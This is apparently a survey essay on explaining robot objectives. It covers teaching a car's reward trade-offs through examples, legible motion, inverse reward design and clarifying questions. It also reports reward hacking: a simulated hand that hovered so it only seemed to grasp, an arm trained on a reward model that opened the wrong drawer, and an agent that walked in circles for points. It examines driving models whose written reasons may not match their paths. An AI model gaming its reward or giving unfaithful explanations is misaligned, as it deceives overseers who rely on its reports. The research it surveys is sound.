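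Huang and colleagues' simulated car maximises a reward function with five weights, including −64 for closeness to another car, −1 for departing from its initial speed and −0.5 for distance from its goal. A passenger could read all five and still not know whether the car would brake or cut in. Narayan (2025) reports in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* that earlier researchers found numerical rewards overwhelm people when the robot's behaviour is complex. Huang and colleagues wanted passengers to get a feel for the trade-offs instead.

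A passenger learns a car's objective slowly from ordinary driving. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the speed limit, so the passenger can't tell which she is riding in.

### Choosing the examples

The car's reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of features φ, which are measurements such as the time lost:

R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The weights θ determine the trade-offs, and in each situation the car takes the path with the highest reward. The passenger doesn't know the true weights, θ\*. The method represents her belief as a probability P(θ) for each set of weights she considers possible. When she sees the car take path ξ, her belief changes by Bayes' rule:

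P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) × P(θ)

Here P(ξ | θ) is how likely she would think that path was if the car had weights θ, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The software searches for the situation where watching the car would most increase her belief in θ\*. It adds that situation to the list and repeats the search until it has ten examples or no further example helps.

A simplified car with two features, closeness to another car and lost time, shows how this works. The car has to move into a lane where another car is driving. Merging in front loses no time but has a closeness of 1. Merging behind has a closeness of 0 but loses some seconds. The penalty for each lost second is 1 point. The passenger thinks the penalty for a closeness of 1 might be 1, 4 or 10 points, all equally likely. The true penalty is 4. The table shows what the car would do for each penalty, with the scores for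 merging in front and behind in brackets.

| Cost of closeness | Merging behind loses 2 seconds | Merging behind loses 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In front (−1 against −2) | In front (−1 against −6) |
| 4 (true) | Behind (−4 against −2) | In front (−4 against −6) |
| 10 | Behind (−10 against −2) | Behind (−10 against −6) |

If the other lane were empty, the car would merge the same way under every possible cost, and the passenger's belief in the true cost would stay at one third. If she sees it give up 2 seconds to merge behind, she can rule out a cost of 1, and her belief in the true cost rises to one half. If she then sees it merge in front to save 6 seconds, she can also rule out a cost of 10 and is certain of the true cost.

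### People as imperfect learners

This calculation assumes that the passenger can work out the best path for every set of weights and notice any departure from it. In the full simulation, slightly different weights produce slightly different curves, so a perfect observer could identify the weights from a single merge. Software designed for such an observer therefore shows only one example, but real people can't tell such similar curves apart.

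Huang and colleagues modelled this limitation in two ways. In one, the passenger rules out a set of weights only if its best path is far enough from the path she saw. In the other, she never rules anything out completely, but considers weights less likely the further away their best path is:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance between the paths, and λ sets how sharply she distinguishes them. Suppose that in the merging example, when a manoeuvre doesn't fit a cost, she cuts that cost's weight to a quarter of what it was, instead of to zero. Her belief in the true cost then rises to 44 per cent after the first example and 67 per cent after the second. One more example of each kind raises it to 89 per cent, which is why software designed for imperfect learners shows more examples.

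The researchers also tried three measures of distance: the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the paths, and whether the paths follow the same strategy, such as merging in front. This produced five models of an imperfect learner rather than six, because the strategy measure gives the same result either way.

### The driving study

The software could choose from 21,216 situations on a three-lane highway, each with one other car. The informative ones involved merging next to the other car, approaching it from behind or being followed closely by it. In each of these, the simulated car had two possible strategies, such as changing lanes or speeding up when followed closely.

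Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the results of the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples chosen for either the perfect learner or one of the five imperfect ones. Then, in each of six new situations, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They gained that many points for a right answer and lost that many for a wrong one.

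The most successful model ruled out weights according to the physical distance between paths. People taught with its examples scored significantly higher than those who saw the single example chosen for a perfect learner (p = 0.025, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in 40). The other models of imperfect learners mostly did little better than the model of a perfect one. The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers picked the best of five models before making this comparison. Showing more examples did not in itself improve the scores.

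To test whether passengers might learn just as much by riding along, the researchers showed another group eight situations chosen at random. People who saw the best model's examples did better than this group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23). The problem was that some people had seen only one side of a trade-off. Those who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to assume that it always merged in front, and they did worse than people who had seen neither.

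Huang and colleagues then made the software add examples until it had covered every strategy. This version did beat random situations (p = 0.049), whereas random situations that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is weak evidence, because it is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and came after several comparisons. The paper also shows the average scores only in a chart. The evidence that one-sided examples do harm is stronger, since people's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of helpful examples they had seen.

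### Testing what people have learned

Teachers normally check that a student has understood an example before moving on. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added such checks. In their example, a delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for each move. The robot first makes a two-move detour around some mud, which shows that it loses more points for mud than for a move. It then drives through mud when the detour would take four moves, which shows that the penalty for mud has a limit. The user then has to predict the robot's route on a new map. If the prediction is wrong, the software shows the right answer and an example aimed at the mistake.

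The researchers compared this method with watching examples alone, using data from 204 people. The routes people predicted fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.24 with the checks and 0.42 without them, a reduction of 43 per cent. Both groups saw the same median number of examples and tests, so the improvement did not come from longer lessons. Most of it came from the harder of two tasks.

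Narayan asked people to correct deliberately wrong routes. The study found no significant improvement, but it had only 39 participants. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers in writing, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted the robot's routes best. Only two mainly copied earlier examples. This supports the assumption that people try to infer a robot's weights, although people who reason this way may just be better at such puzzles. Both studies used small grids with coloured shapes in place of mud and other features, so they provide little evidence about how people would learn from a real car in traffic.

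### Legible motion

A robot can also make its goal clear while it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legible and predictable motion mathematically. Suppose an arm is reaching for one of two cups side by side. The shortest reach is the most predictable, but at first it could be heading for either cup. A reach that swings outwards, away from the other cup, is longer but more legible because it reveals the target sooner.

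*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) connects this to the driving examples. In both cases, the person uses Bayes' rule to infer either the robot's goal or its weights from what the robot does. People also exaggerate their movements when they want a partner to see what they are reaching for.

For each possible goal G, the observer asks how much of a detour the movement so far would be:

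P(G | path so far) ∝ e^(−extra cost) × P(G)

extra cost = C(path so far) + C(best way on to G) − C(best way from the start to G)

The cost C can be the length of the path. Suppose the cups are 20 centimetres apart, each about 41 centimetres from the hand, and the observer initially considers them equally likely targets. Halfway along the shortest reach, the hand is 20.6 centimetres from its target and 25.0 from the other cup. With lengths measured in units of 10 centimetres, the observer gives the true target a probability of 61 per cent. Swinging the hand 10 centimetres further out makes the whole reach only about 4 centimetres longer. The hand is then still 20.6 centimetres from its target but 32.0 from the other cup, and the probability rises to 76 per cent.

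The legibility of the movement is a weighted average of the probability given to the true goal G\* at each moment t:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments. A common choice is T − t, where T is how long the movement takes. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still measures legibility this way.

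In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested the theory on 432 people recruited online. They showed videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. Their average score, which rewarded early correct answers, was 6.75 for legible reaches and 5.73 for predictable ones. Guessing at random times would have scored 2.5.

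Other viewers drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The direct reach matched their expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula works only if the engineer's idea of an efficient movement matches the observer's.

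Too much exaggeration confuses viewers. In a further experiment, wider swings made the target clearer only up to a point. Halfway through the widest swing, viewers were less confident about the target than with a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was reaching for neither object.

### A robot in a corridor

Unlike these viewers, who only had to watch, people who share a corridor with a robot must also get past it. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor 2 metres wide while a wheeled Stretch 2 robot drove the other way. The robot ran five versions of its software with each person. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and how competent people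 rated the robot on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Time before closest approach | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side already emerging | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Passing side, chosen from a prediction of the person's side | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

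Signalling the destination did not help because the robot could only be going to one place. The person needed to know which side it would pass on. The two best-rated versions also adapted to the person's movements, which may explain part of their success. But the version that picked a side at random did not adapt, and it still settled encounters about a second earlier than the version without signals.

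None of the versions made people significantly more likely to say they could quickly tell where the robot was going. With the signals, encounters also settled sooner for another 45 people, who were listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone as they walked, although they rated the versions much the same. Legible motion can therefore help people coordinate with a robot even if they don't notice a difference.

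Other recent work applies legibility to learned policies and assistive robots. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) both build legibility into neural networks that generate movements. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot helping a user with a task moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred for the user. A user who sees the arm lean towards the wrong cup could correct it early. When motion can't resolve the ambiguity, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that the robot give way or ask.

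### What examples convey and what they omit

The household robot could say that it avoids the rug if the detour is short, but the old man wouldn't know how short. With the scores used earlier, crossing the rug loses 4.5 points for the extra risk of spills, and each second takes off 1 point. The robot could show him one trip where it goes round the rug because the detour adds only 4 seconds, and another where it crosses because the detour would add 5. A sentence could state this limit but couldn't cover five features in moving traffic. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, found that good examples often reveal trade-offs that people would not have predicted, though learning from them can take more mental effort.

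The software that drives the car also produces the examples, so they show what it really does in those situations, whereas a sentence might describe something else. The choice of examples can still mislead. If a manufacturer showed only polite merges, passengers would probably assume that the car never cuts in, the same mistake made by the people who saw one-sided examples. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) similarly extended the mathematics of legible motion to deception.

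Even honestly chosen examples can leave the car's objective unclear. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a paper noting that several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Huang and colleagues assume that passengers already know which features matter. If the car brakes beside a lorry, a passenger who doesn't know which features matter might think it is obeying a speed limit. A short explanation would correct her, and the researchers suggest combining examples with language in future work.

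The method also requires the true weights of the car's objective, because the software chooses examples by how strongly they indicate those weights. A neural policy trained by imitation has no explicit objective weights, so its engineers could show recordings of it driving but could not use this calculation to choose the most informative ones.

No set of examples can explain why the objective is worth having. Huang and colleagues chose the car's weights themselves and described the result as not overly cautious about keeping away from other cars. Like the household robot's penalty for spills, these weights don't include the reasons behind them, so a passenger could learn to predict the car perfectly without finding out whether anyone had considered her safety. She might still see that she dislikes the trade-off and decide not to ride. But if the weights didn't match what the designers meant,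 only someone who already knew their intent could spot the mistake from the examples.

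## A robot hand that seemed to grasp: when the programmed goal is not the intended one

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran into a mistake of this kind while training simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it only seemed to be grasping it. The robot's reward came from people who judged the videos, so the mistake was not caused by a faulty formula.

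### How people's approval became the goal

Many tasks are easy to recognise but hard to score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of cleaning a table, where an engineer would have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings. They let people's choices define the task instead:

1. The robot acts, at first randomly, and the software picks pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long.
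2. A person chooses the clip that looks closer to the goal, or marks the two as equally good.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to score the robot's behaviour so that its scores predict these choices.
4. Training adjusts the robot's policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model treats the choice between clips A and B as a matter of probability:

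P(person prefers A) = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Here R_A is the total score for clip A. If a clip of the hand on the object scores 2 and a clip of the hand beside it scores 0, the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 88 per cent of the time. Training changes the scores until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

A real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object looked alike on video. People who can't tell two clips apart will favour neither, and the formula fits their choices only if the reward model gives both clips the same score. So the hovering hand could earn as much reward as the grasping one. Hovering was probably also easier to learn, since the fingers didn't have to close around anything. Giving the reward model the hand's exact position would not have helped, because training fitted its scores to the choices of people who couldn't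 judge depth.

OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. The method was otherwise useful. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the same task, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

Christiano and colleagues found a different fault when they collected all the judgements at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. The robot hand example shows that even continued feedback isn't enough if people can't see what is wrong.

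### What the hand could have told its engineers

If an engineer had asked the robot what it was doing, and its software took the answer from the name of the task, the robot would have replied, "I am grasping the object." That answer would have hidden the fault, because it states the intended goal and matches the misleading video. A truthful report of the learned goal, such as "I am placing my hand so that, on camera, I appear to be holding the object," would have exposed the fault.

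A report can also be true but too general to help. "I do what people watching the video approve of" would be just as true of a hand that really grasped the object. The engineer would learn more from a plain fact about the result, such as that no finger was touching the object.

The robot had no stored sentence it could have used to give the truthful report, only the weights of its networks. Researchers now search such networks for signs of a goal, but an engineer could have found this fault without looking inside them, by moving the camera. The hand would either have moved to block the new view, showing that it was following the picture, or stayed where it was, revealing the gap between it and the object. Carefully chosen examples, like those that taught passengers about the simulated car, would not have revealed the gap if they all showed the view from the original camera position.

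### Wiener's warning

In 1943, Norbert Wiener helped define purpose as steering towards a goal by correcting errors. He later worried about machines that steer towards the wrong goal. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagines a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

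His warning concerns machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene. He wrote that anyone who uses one had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The hovering hand literally imitated the intended action by appearing to grasp.

Wiener thought people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. An explanation therefore has to come in time, and it has to reach someone who can recognise the mistake. Even if the bottle factory had reported its goal accurately every morning, the report would have helped only if the owner had compared it with his sales.

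### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Having people judge thousands of clips is slow, so engineers increasingly use vision-language models instead, which take in both images and text. *RoboReward* (2026) used such a model to score a real robot arm's attempts during training. The arm's success rate rose from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer and from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey.

These judges can be misled too. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) warns that when a model wrongly gives high scores to situations that don't complete the task, training draws the robot towards them. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that a model can also give the same movement contradictory scores when someone rephrases the task.

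Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. For comparison, they trained other copies with a signal from the simulator that showed whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

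| Source of the reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with a correction | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's scores improved the robot's success rate but also nearly tripled the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have missed this problem. She might also have missed it after testing whether Robometer could distinguish successes from failures. It generally could, because the arm achieved very little in most failed attempts.

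The explanation lies in which attempts the training replaces. In simulation, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to attempts that opened the wrong drawer and 0.32 to all attempts together. In the simplest mathematical model of such training, the frequency of each attempt changes as follows:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score ÷ β)

When β is large, the policy stays close to its earlier behaviour, and any outcome that scores above average becomes more common. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above average, so the robot did it more often, even though success scored slightly higher.

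Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that engineers can run before training. They let the untrained policy make a few hundred attempts, label the results and check whether wrong-object attempts outscore the attempts they would replace. The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. In one study, where the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent, as the test had predicted.

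Their correction removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, redraws the scene and gets a new score from Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if nothing happened.

"I am opening the drawer" would be a true answer from this robot even if it had the wrong drawer. A user would have to ask why it chose that drawer rather than the middle one. Robometer's scores largely failed to reflect which drawer was opened. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

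### Rewards written by language models

Engineers can also have a language model write the code for the reward function. In a system called Eureka, the model writes several versions, the software trains a simulated robot with each, and the model uses the results to improve its code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical machines, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of tasks.

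Success in simulation does not always carry over to a real machine. A four-legged robot trained with one of Eureka's rewards did not walk at all outside the simulator. A later system, DrEureka, also had the language model choose how to vary the simulated conditions during training. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, DrEureka's best policy walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a policy designed by people.

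Unlike Robometer's scores, a reward written as code can be read and corrected line by line, so some faults are easy to explain. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting these points and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. "I get points for walking" would have been a faithful explanation of its behaviour, and anyone who heard it could have seen what to change.

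The language model was much better at repairing its rewards when the researchers told it what might be wrong. On the key-and-door task, success averaged 69 per cent when the model received only the test results and 98 per cent when it also received a list of common faults and a diagnosis. With the list but no diagnosis, it averaged 88 per cent. When Wang and colleagues gave language models the same list before the models wrote their first version, further rounds of correction brought no statistically reliable improvement, so much of the benefit probably came from the list. These tests used small grid worlds and simple simulated robots, and faults in a real household may be harder to name in advance.

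### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these robots follow their reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should instead treat its reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that travels to a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. A robot that followed this reward literally might take a short cut through lava.

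The method starts from an assumption about designers: they tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In mathematical form,

P(written | intended) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the value, according to the intended reward, of what the robot would do in the training environment if it followed the written one. The number β represents how good designers are at choosing rewards. If β is 0, the written reward reveals nothing about the intended one. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

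P(intended | written) ∝ (e^(βV) ÷ Z) × P(intended)

P(intended) is the probability the robot assigned to that intention beforehand. For each possible intention, Z is the sum of e^(βV) over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by Z accounts for how well the other rewards would have served her.

For a small example, suppose that Alice's training map offers two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. Her written reward takes off 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. By oversight, it also takes off only 1 for lava. The robot considers three possible intentions, all equally likely at first, and assumes that Alice could have written any of them as her reward. With β set to 1, the formula gives these results:

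| What Alice may have intended | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability after seeing her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she wrote | −6 | −12 | 45% |
| The same, but lava costs 20 | −6 | −12 | 45% |
| The same, but grass costs only 1 | −6 | −4 | 10% |

The third possibility becomes unlikely because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have written a reward that sent the robot across it. The robot can't choose between the first two because Alice has no chance to show what she thinks of lava on a map without any.

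Now the robot arrives somewhere new, where the short way crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses seven squares of dirt. The written reward gives the short way −3 and the detour −7, so a robot that follows it literally drives into the lava. If lava is worth −20, the short way scores −22. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare the worst plausible score for each route, so it chooses the detour at −7 over the short way at −22.

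Such a robot could also give an unusually informative explanation: "I went round because nobody tested my instructions on this kind of ground." This would accurately describe how it chose and show Alice what she had left out, but the robot still could not explain why lava is bad.

### Results and assumptions

In simulated worlds of this kind, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped in a test with two sensors, where both correctly identified the target during training but the written reward relied on only one of them. Later the robot met lava that one sensor misidentified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could drive to the lava, while one using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors identified as the target.

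The researchers also tried a harder version in which the robot had no category for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The robot still avoided lava when its reward depended directly on those numbers. Avoiding lava became much harder when other software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because that software could label lava as a target.

Several of the method's assumptions could fail outside such worlds:

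- The robot must know which situations the designer had in mind. Engineers may not have recorded them.
- The written reward must work reasonably well in those situations. The hovering hand would break this assumption, because its reward was already wrong during training. A robot that applied inverse reward design to it would have taken the faulty reward as evidence that hovering was good.
- The robot's list of possible intentions must include something close to the real one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of measurements, and many human wishes don't fit that form.
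- The designer's mistakes must be more or less random. People who always forget the same kind of hazard would mislead the robot.

Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as the lava. The old man's robot might refuse to touch a new teapot, even though his daughter would want it moved. The researchers expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper on the same method, assumes that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly, so she may be unable to write it down even if she can recognise good behaviour.

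### Asking what the user meant

A robot that asks questions needs to recognize when it is unsure. *CLARA* (2026), which has a model ask questions about vague requests, found that without guidance, vision-language models overestimate how well they understand such requests.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested a method on a real arm. In one task, the arm had to put a green cup into a bin labelled "clean" or one labelled "dirty". The instruction might name the bin, or it might just be "move the cup to a bin". The software worked as follows:

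1. It generated ten possible movements and predicted what would happen after each.
2. A vision-language model described the predicted results in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the clean bin".
3. Another model estimated how likely each description was to be what the user wanted. It could also choose "none of the above".
4. The software kept every option above a certain probability. If one movement remained, the robot carried it out. If several options remained, it asked the user.
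5. If only "none of the above" remained, it asked a person to guide the arm, and used the corrections for further training.

Suppose the cut-off is 20 per cent. For "move the cup to a bin", the model might give the clean bin 55 per cent and the dirty one 40 per cent, so the robot would ask. If the user named the dirty bin and the model gave it 90 per cent, the robot would act.

The researchers set the cut-off with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They collected 80 examples, half of them ambiguous, and marked every acceptable option in each. They chose a cut-off that would keep all the acceptable options in at least 85 per cent of similar cases. This guarantee holds only if the new cases are similar and the descriptions of the movements are accurate.

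They also had the model consider what the user might have left unsaid. Suppose someone tells the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that is only asked to choose will probably pick one of them. If it first has to list possible intentions, it will include the possibility that the user is left-handed, and so give some weight to "none of the above".

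Yuan and colleagues tested the robot with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. In the cup task, a similar system that never asked questions raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added about 15 more points for ambiguous instructions, but that is only around three of 20 trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The robot also has to avoid asking too often. When the researchers had the model reason step by step before estimating the probabilities, some versions chose to ask a question almost every time.

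The choice of question matters too. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) describe software that asks about the feature that best separates the possible objects. If three books differ in colour but not in size, it asks whether the user wants the red, orange or white one. When two features work equally well, it asks about the one people find easier to remember. The software identified the right object after one question in 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 79.4 per cent when a vision-language model worded the question freely. The researchers tested it online with photographs and have not yet tried it on a robot.

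Questions like these would help with the old man's cups. A robot told to clear the table could ask, "Shall I take the full one as well?" The answer would settle the goal without revealing the purpose, and would depend on whom the robot asked. The old man might tell it to leave his tea alone, while his daughter might want the cup moved away from the edge. She would probably mention the scalds only if the robot asked her why.

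Asking the user also works only if the software considers the right alternatives and the user can tell them apart. If the people watching videos of the simulated hand had been asked whether it was holding the object, they would have said yes.

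## Self-driving models that write out their reasons

The people who trained the simulated hand could judge it only by its movements. Some newer machines write out their reasons before they move, so a person can compare those reasons with what the machine does. Researchers have tested such reasons most thoroughly in driving models, because they have many recorded drives and can measure a planned path exactly.

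Many of these tests use Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip company NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced what NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. For example, the model might write that it is moving slightly left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane.

### From camera images to a path

Suppose a fallen tree lies across the car's lane. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use this example and trained a planner of their own that would deal with it in four steps:

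1. It describes the scene. A tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear, and the line between them is dashed.
2. It writes a justification. The car can't continue in this lane, but it may cross a dashed line.
3. It chooses a manoeuvre from a fixed list, with one label for speed and one for direction, such as "lane change left".
4. It outputs a path of 24 points, a quarter of a second apart, which covers the next six seconds.

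*WorkDrive* (2026) uses a similar order for roadworks: reasons, then one of five steering choices, then a path. Such a trace justifies the method, which SHRDLU's list of goals did not, but it doesn't explain the purpose of the journey. Foutter and colleagues' planner is given its objective in a phrase such as "merge onto a highway", and has no information about why the passenger is travelling.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes Alpamayo's two main parts. A vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and then writes its reasons one word or part of a word at a time. A path generator refines random numbers into a path. It can draw on everything the vision-language model has processed, including the images, the motion record and the written reasons. The tree can therefore affect the path through the images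 even if the reasons don't mention it.

Google's Gemini model wrote the reasons in the training data, because people don't write down why they steer. Foutter and colleagues gave Gemini a camera image with the driver's actual path drawn on it, a view of the path from above and a chart of the car's speed. Gemini then had to justify the driver's decision without mentioning the path or the chart. It worked backwards from what the driver did, though the text reads as if the reasoning led to the decision.

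*XCoT-VLA* (2026) points out that the same movement can have different causes. Its method collects reasons from several vision-language models and keeps the one they agree on most. That reason is plausible but may still be wrong, since a driver who slowed down near a crossing may have been looking for a house number. Swartout expected the same difficulty with any program that tried to infer a programmer's reasons from finished code.

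### Removing the tree

The fallen tree suggests a simple test. Researchers can erase the tree from the camera images, run the model again and see whether the reasons and the path both change. There are four possible results:

| New reasons | New path | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No longer mention a tree | Straight on | The tree affected both the words and the driving |
| No longer mention a tree | Still changes lane | Something other than the tree produced the lane change |
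| Still mention a tree | Straight on | The car responds to the tree, but the words do not |
| Still mention a tree | Still changes lane | Neither depended on the tree |

A model that gives the result in the top row has done well, but its path may still not depend on its words at all. The tree was in the images, which both parts of the model use, so the path could have come from the images alone. To find out whether the words affect the path, researchers also have to keep the tree in the images and change the words.

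### Reasons that help and reasons that are true

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the model's decisions, even if the reasoning isn't faithful. The 28-point gain from embodied chain-of-thought, for instance, was evidence only that the reasoning was functional.

The researchers looked for a connection between the two properties in two Alpamayo models. One had learned only by imitating annotated drives, while the other had then also been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training favours those that earn a higher reward. An annotator read both models' reasons for 200 scenes and judged whether the reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the picture. The researchers separately measured which model's path was closer to the human driver's.

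Better paths were only weakly connected with better reasons, though the two should usually occur together if the reasons guided the driving. The model with reinforcement learning improved its sideways position most reliably when its reasons had also improved. But its sideways position also improved often when neither model's reasons fitted the scene, and sometimes when the annotator preferred the other model's reasons. When the two models' reasons were of similar quality, its position along the road improved about equally whether or not those reasons fitted the scene.

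These results measure whether good reasons and good paths occur together, not whether any particular sentence influenced a path. Some of the groups are also small, because the 200 scenes were split into several. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a car that drives better also explains itself better.

### Five checks and a critic called Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues then split faithfulness into five comparisons that a judge can make from a finished trace. A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five.

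| What the judge compares | How a trace could fail in the tree example |
|---|---|
| Camera image and scene description | The text describes an empty road |
| Scene description and justification | The justification mentions a cyclist who is not in the scene |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The text argues for moving left, but the label is "lane keeping" |
| Manoeuvre and path | The label is "lane change left", but the path stays in the lane |
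| Justification and path | The text describes slowing down first, but the car speeds up |

The last comparison catches faults that the coarse labels miss. For example, the label "lane change left" still fits a car that speeds up while moving left. The second comparison is less strict in practice than in the table, because the judge is told to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written scene description. A justification could therefore pass even if it has no connection to that description.

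People could not check millions of traces, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to do it. They collected 40,000 traces, split equally among four sources: Gemini's annotations, their planner's own output, traces with one part replaced by a part from another trace, and traces into which Gemini had inserted a subtle error. Gemini labelled each comparison as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 traces, its labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Trained on these labels, Pinocchio reached 87 per cent accuracy on traces not used in training, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

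During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward has two main parts:

reward = −(average distance from the human driver's path) + Σ log c

In this formula, c is the probability Pinocchio gives to a comparison being consistent, and the sum covers all five comparisons. A further term rewards the correct layout. If every comparison gets 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72. With the terms simply added, one inconsistent comparison lowers the planner's reward as much as an extra 2.2 metres of average error, so training pushes the planner to keep all five consistent.

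### What the gains measure

The researchers trained planners with different rewards on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. They used Gemini to judge the consistency of the traces. The table leaves out two alternative rewards.

| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Average path error | Traces that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
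| An accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasons that agree with the expert annotations | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| An accurate path and a high score from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

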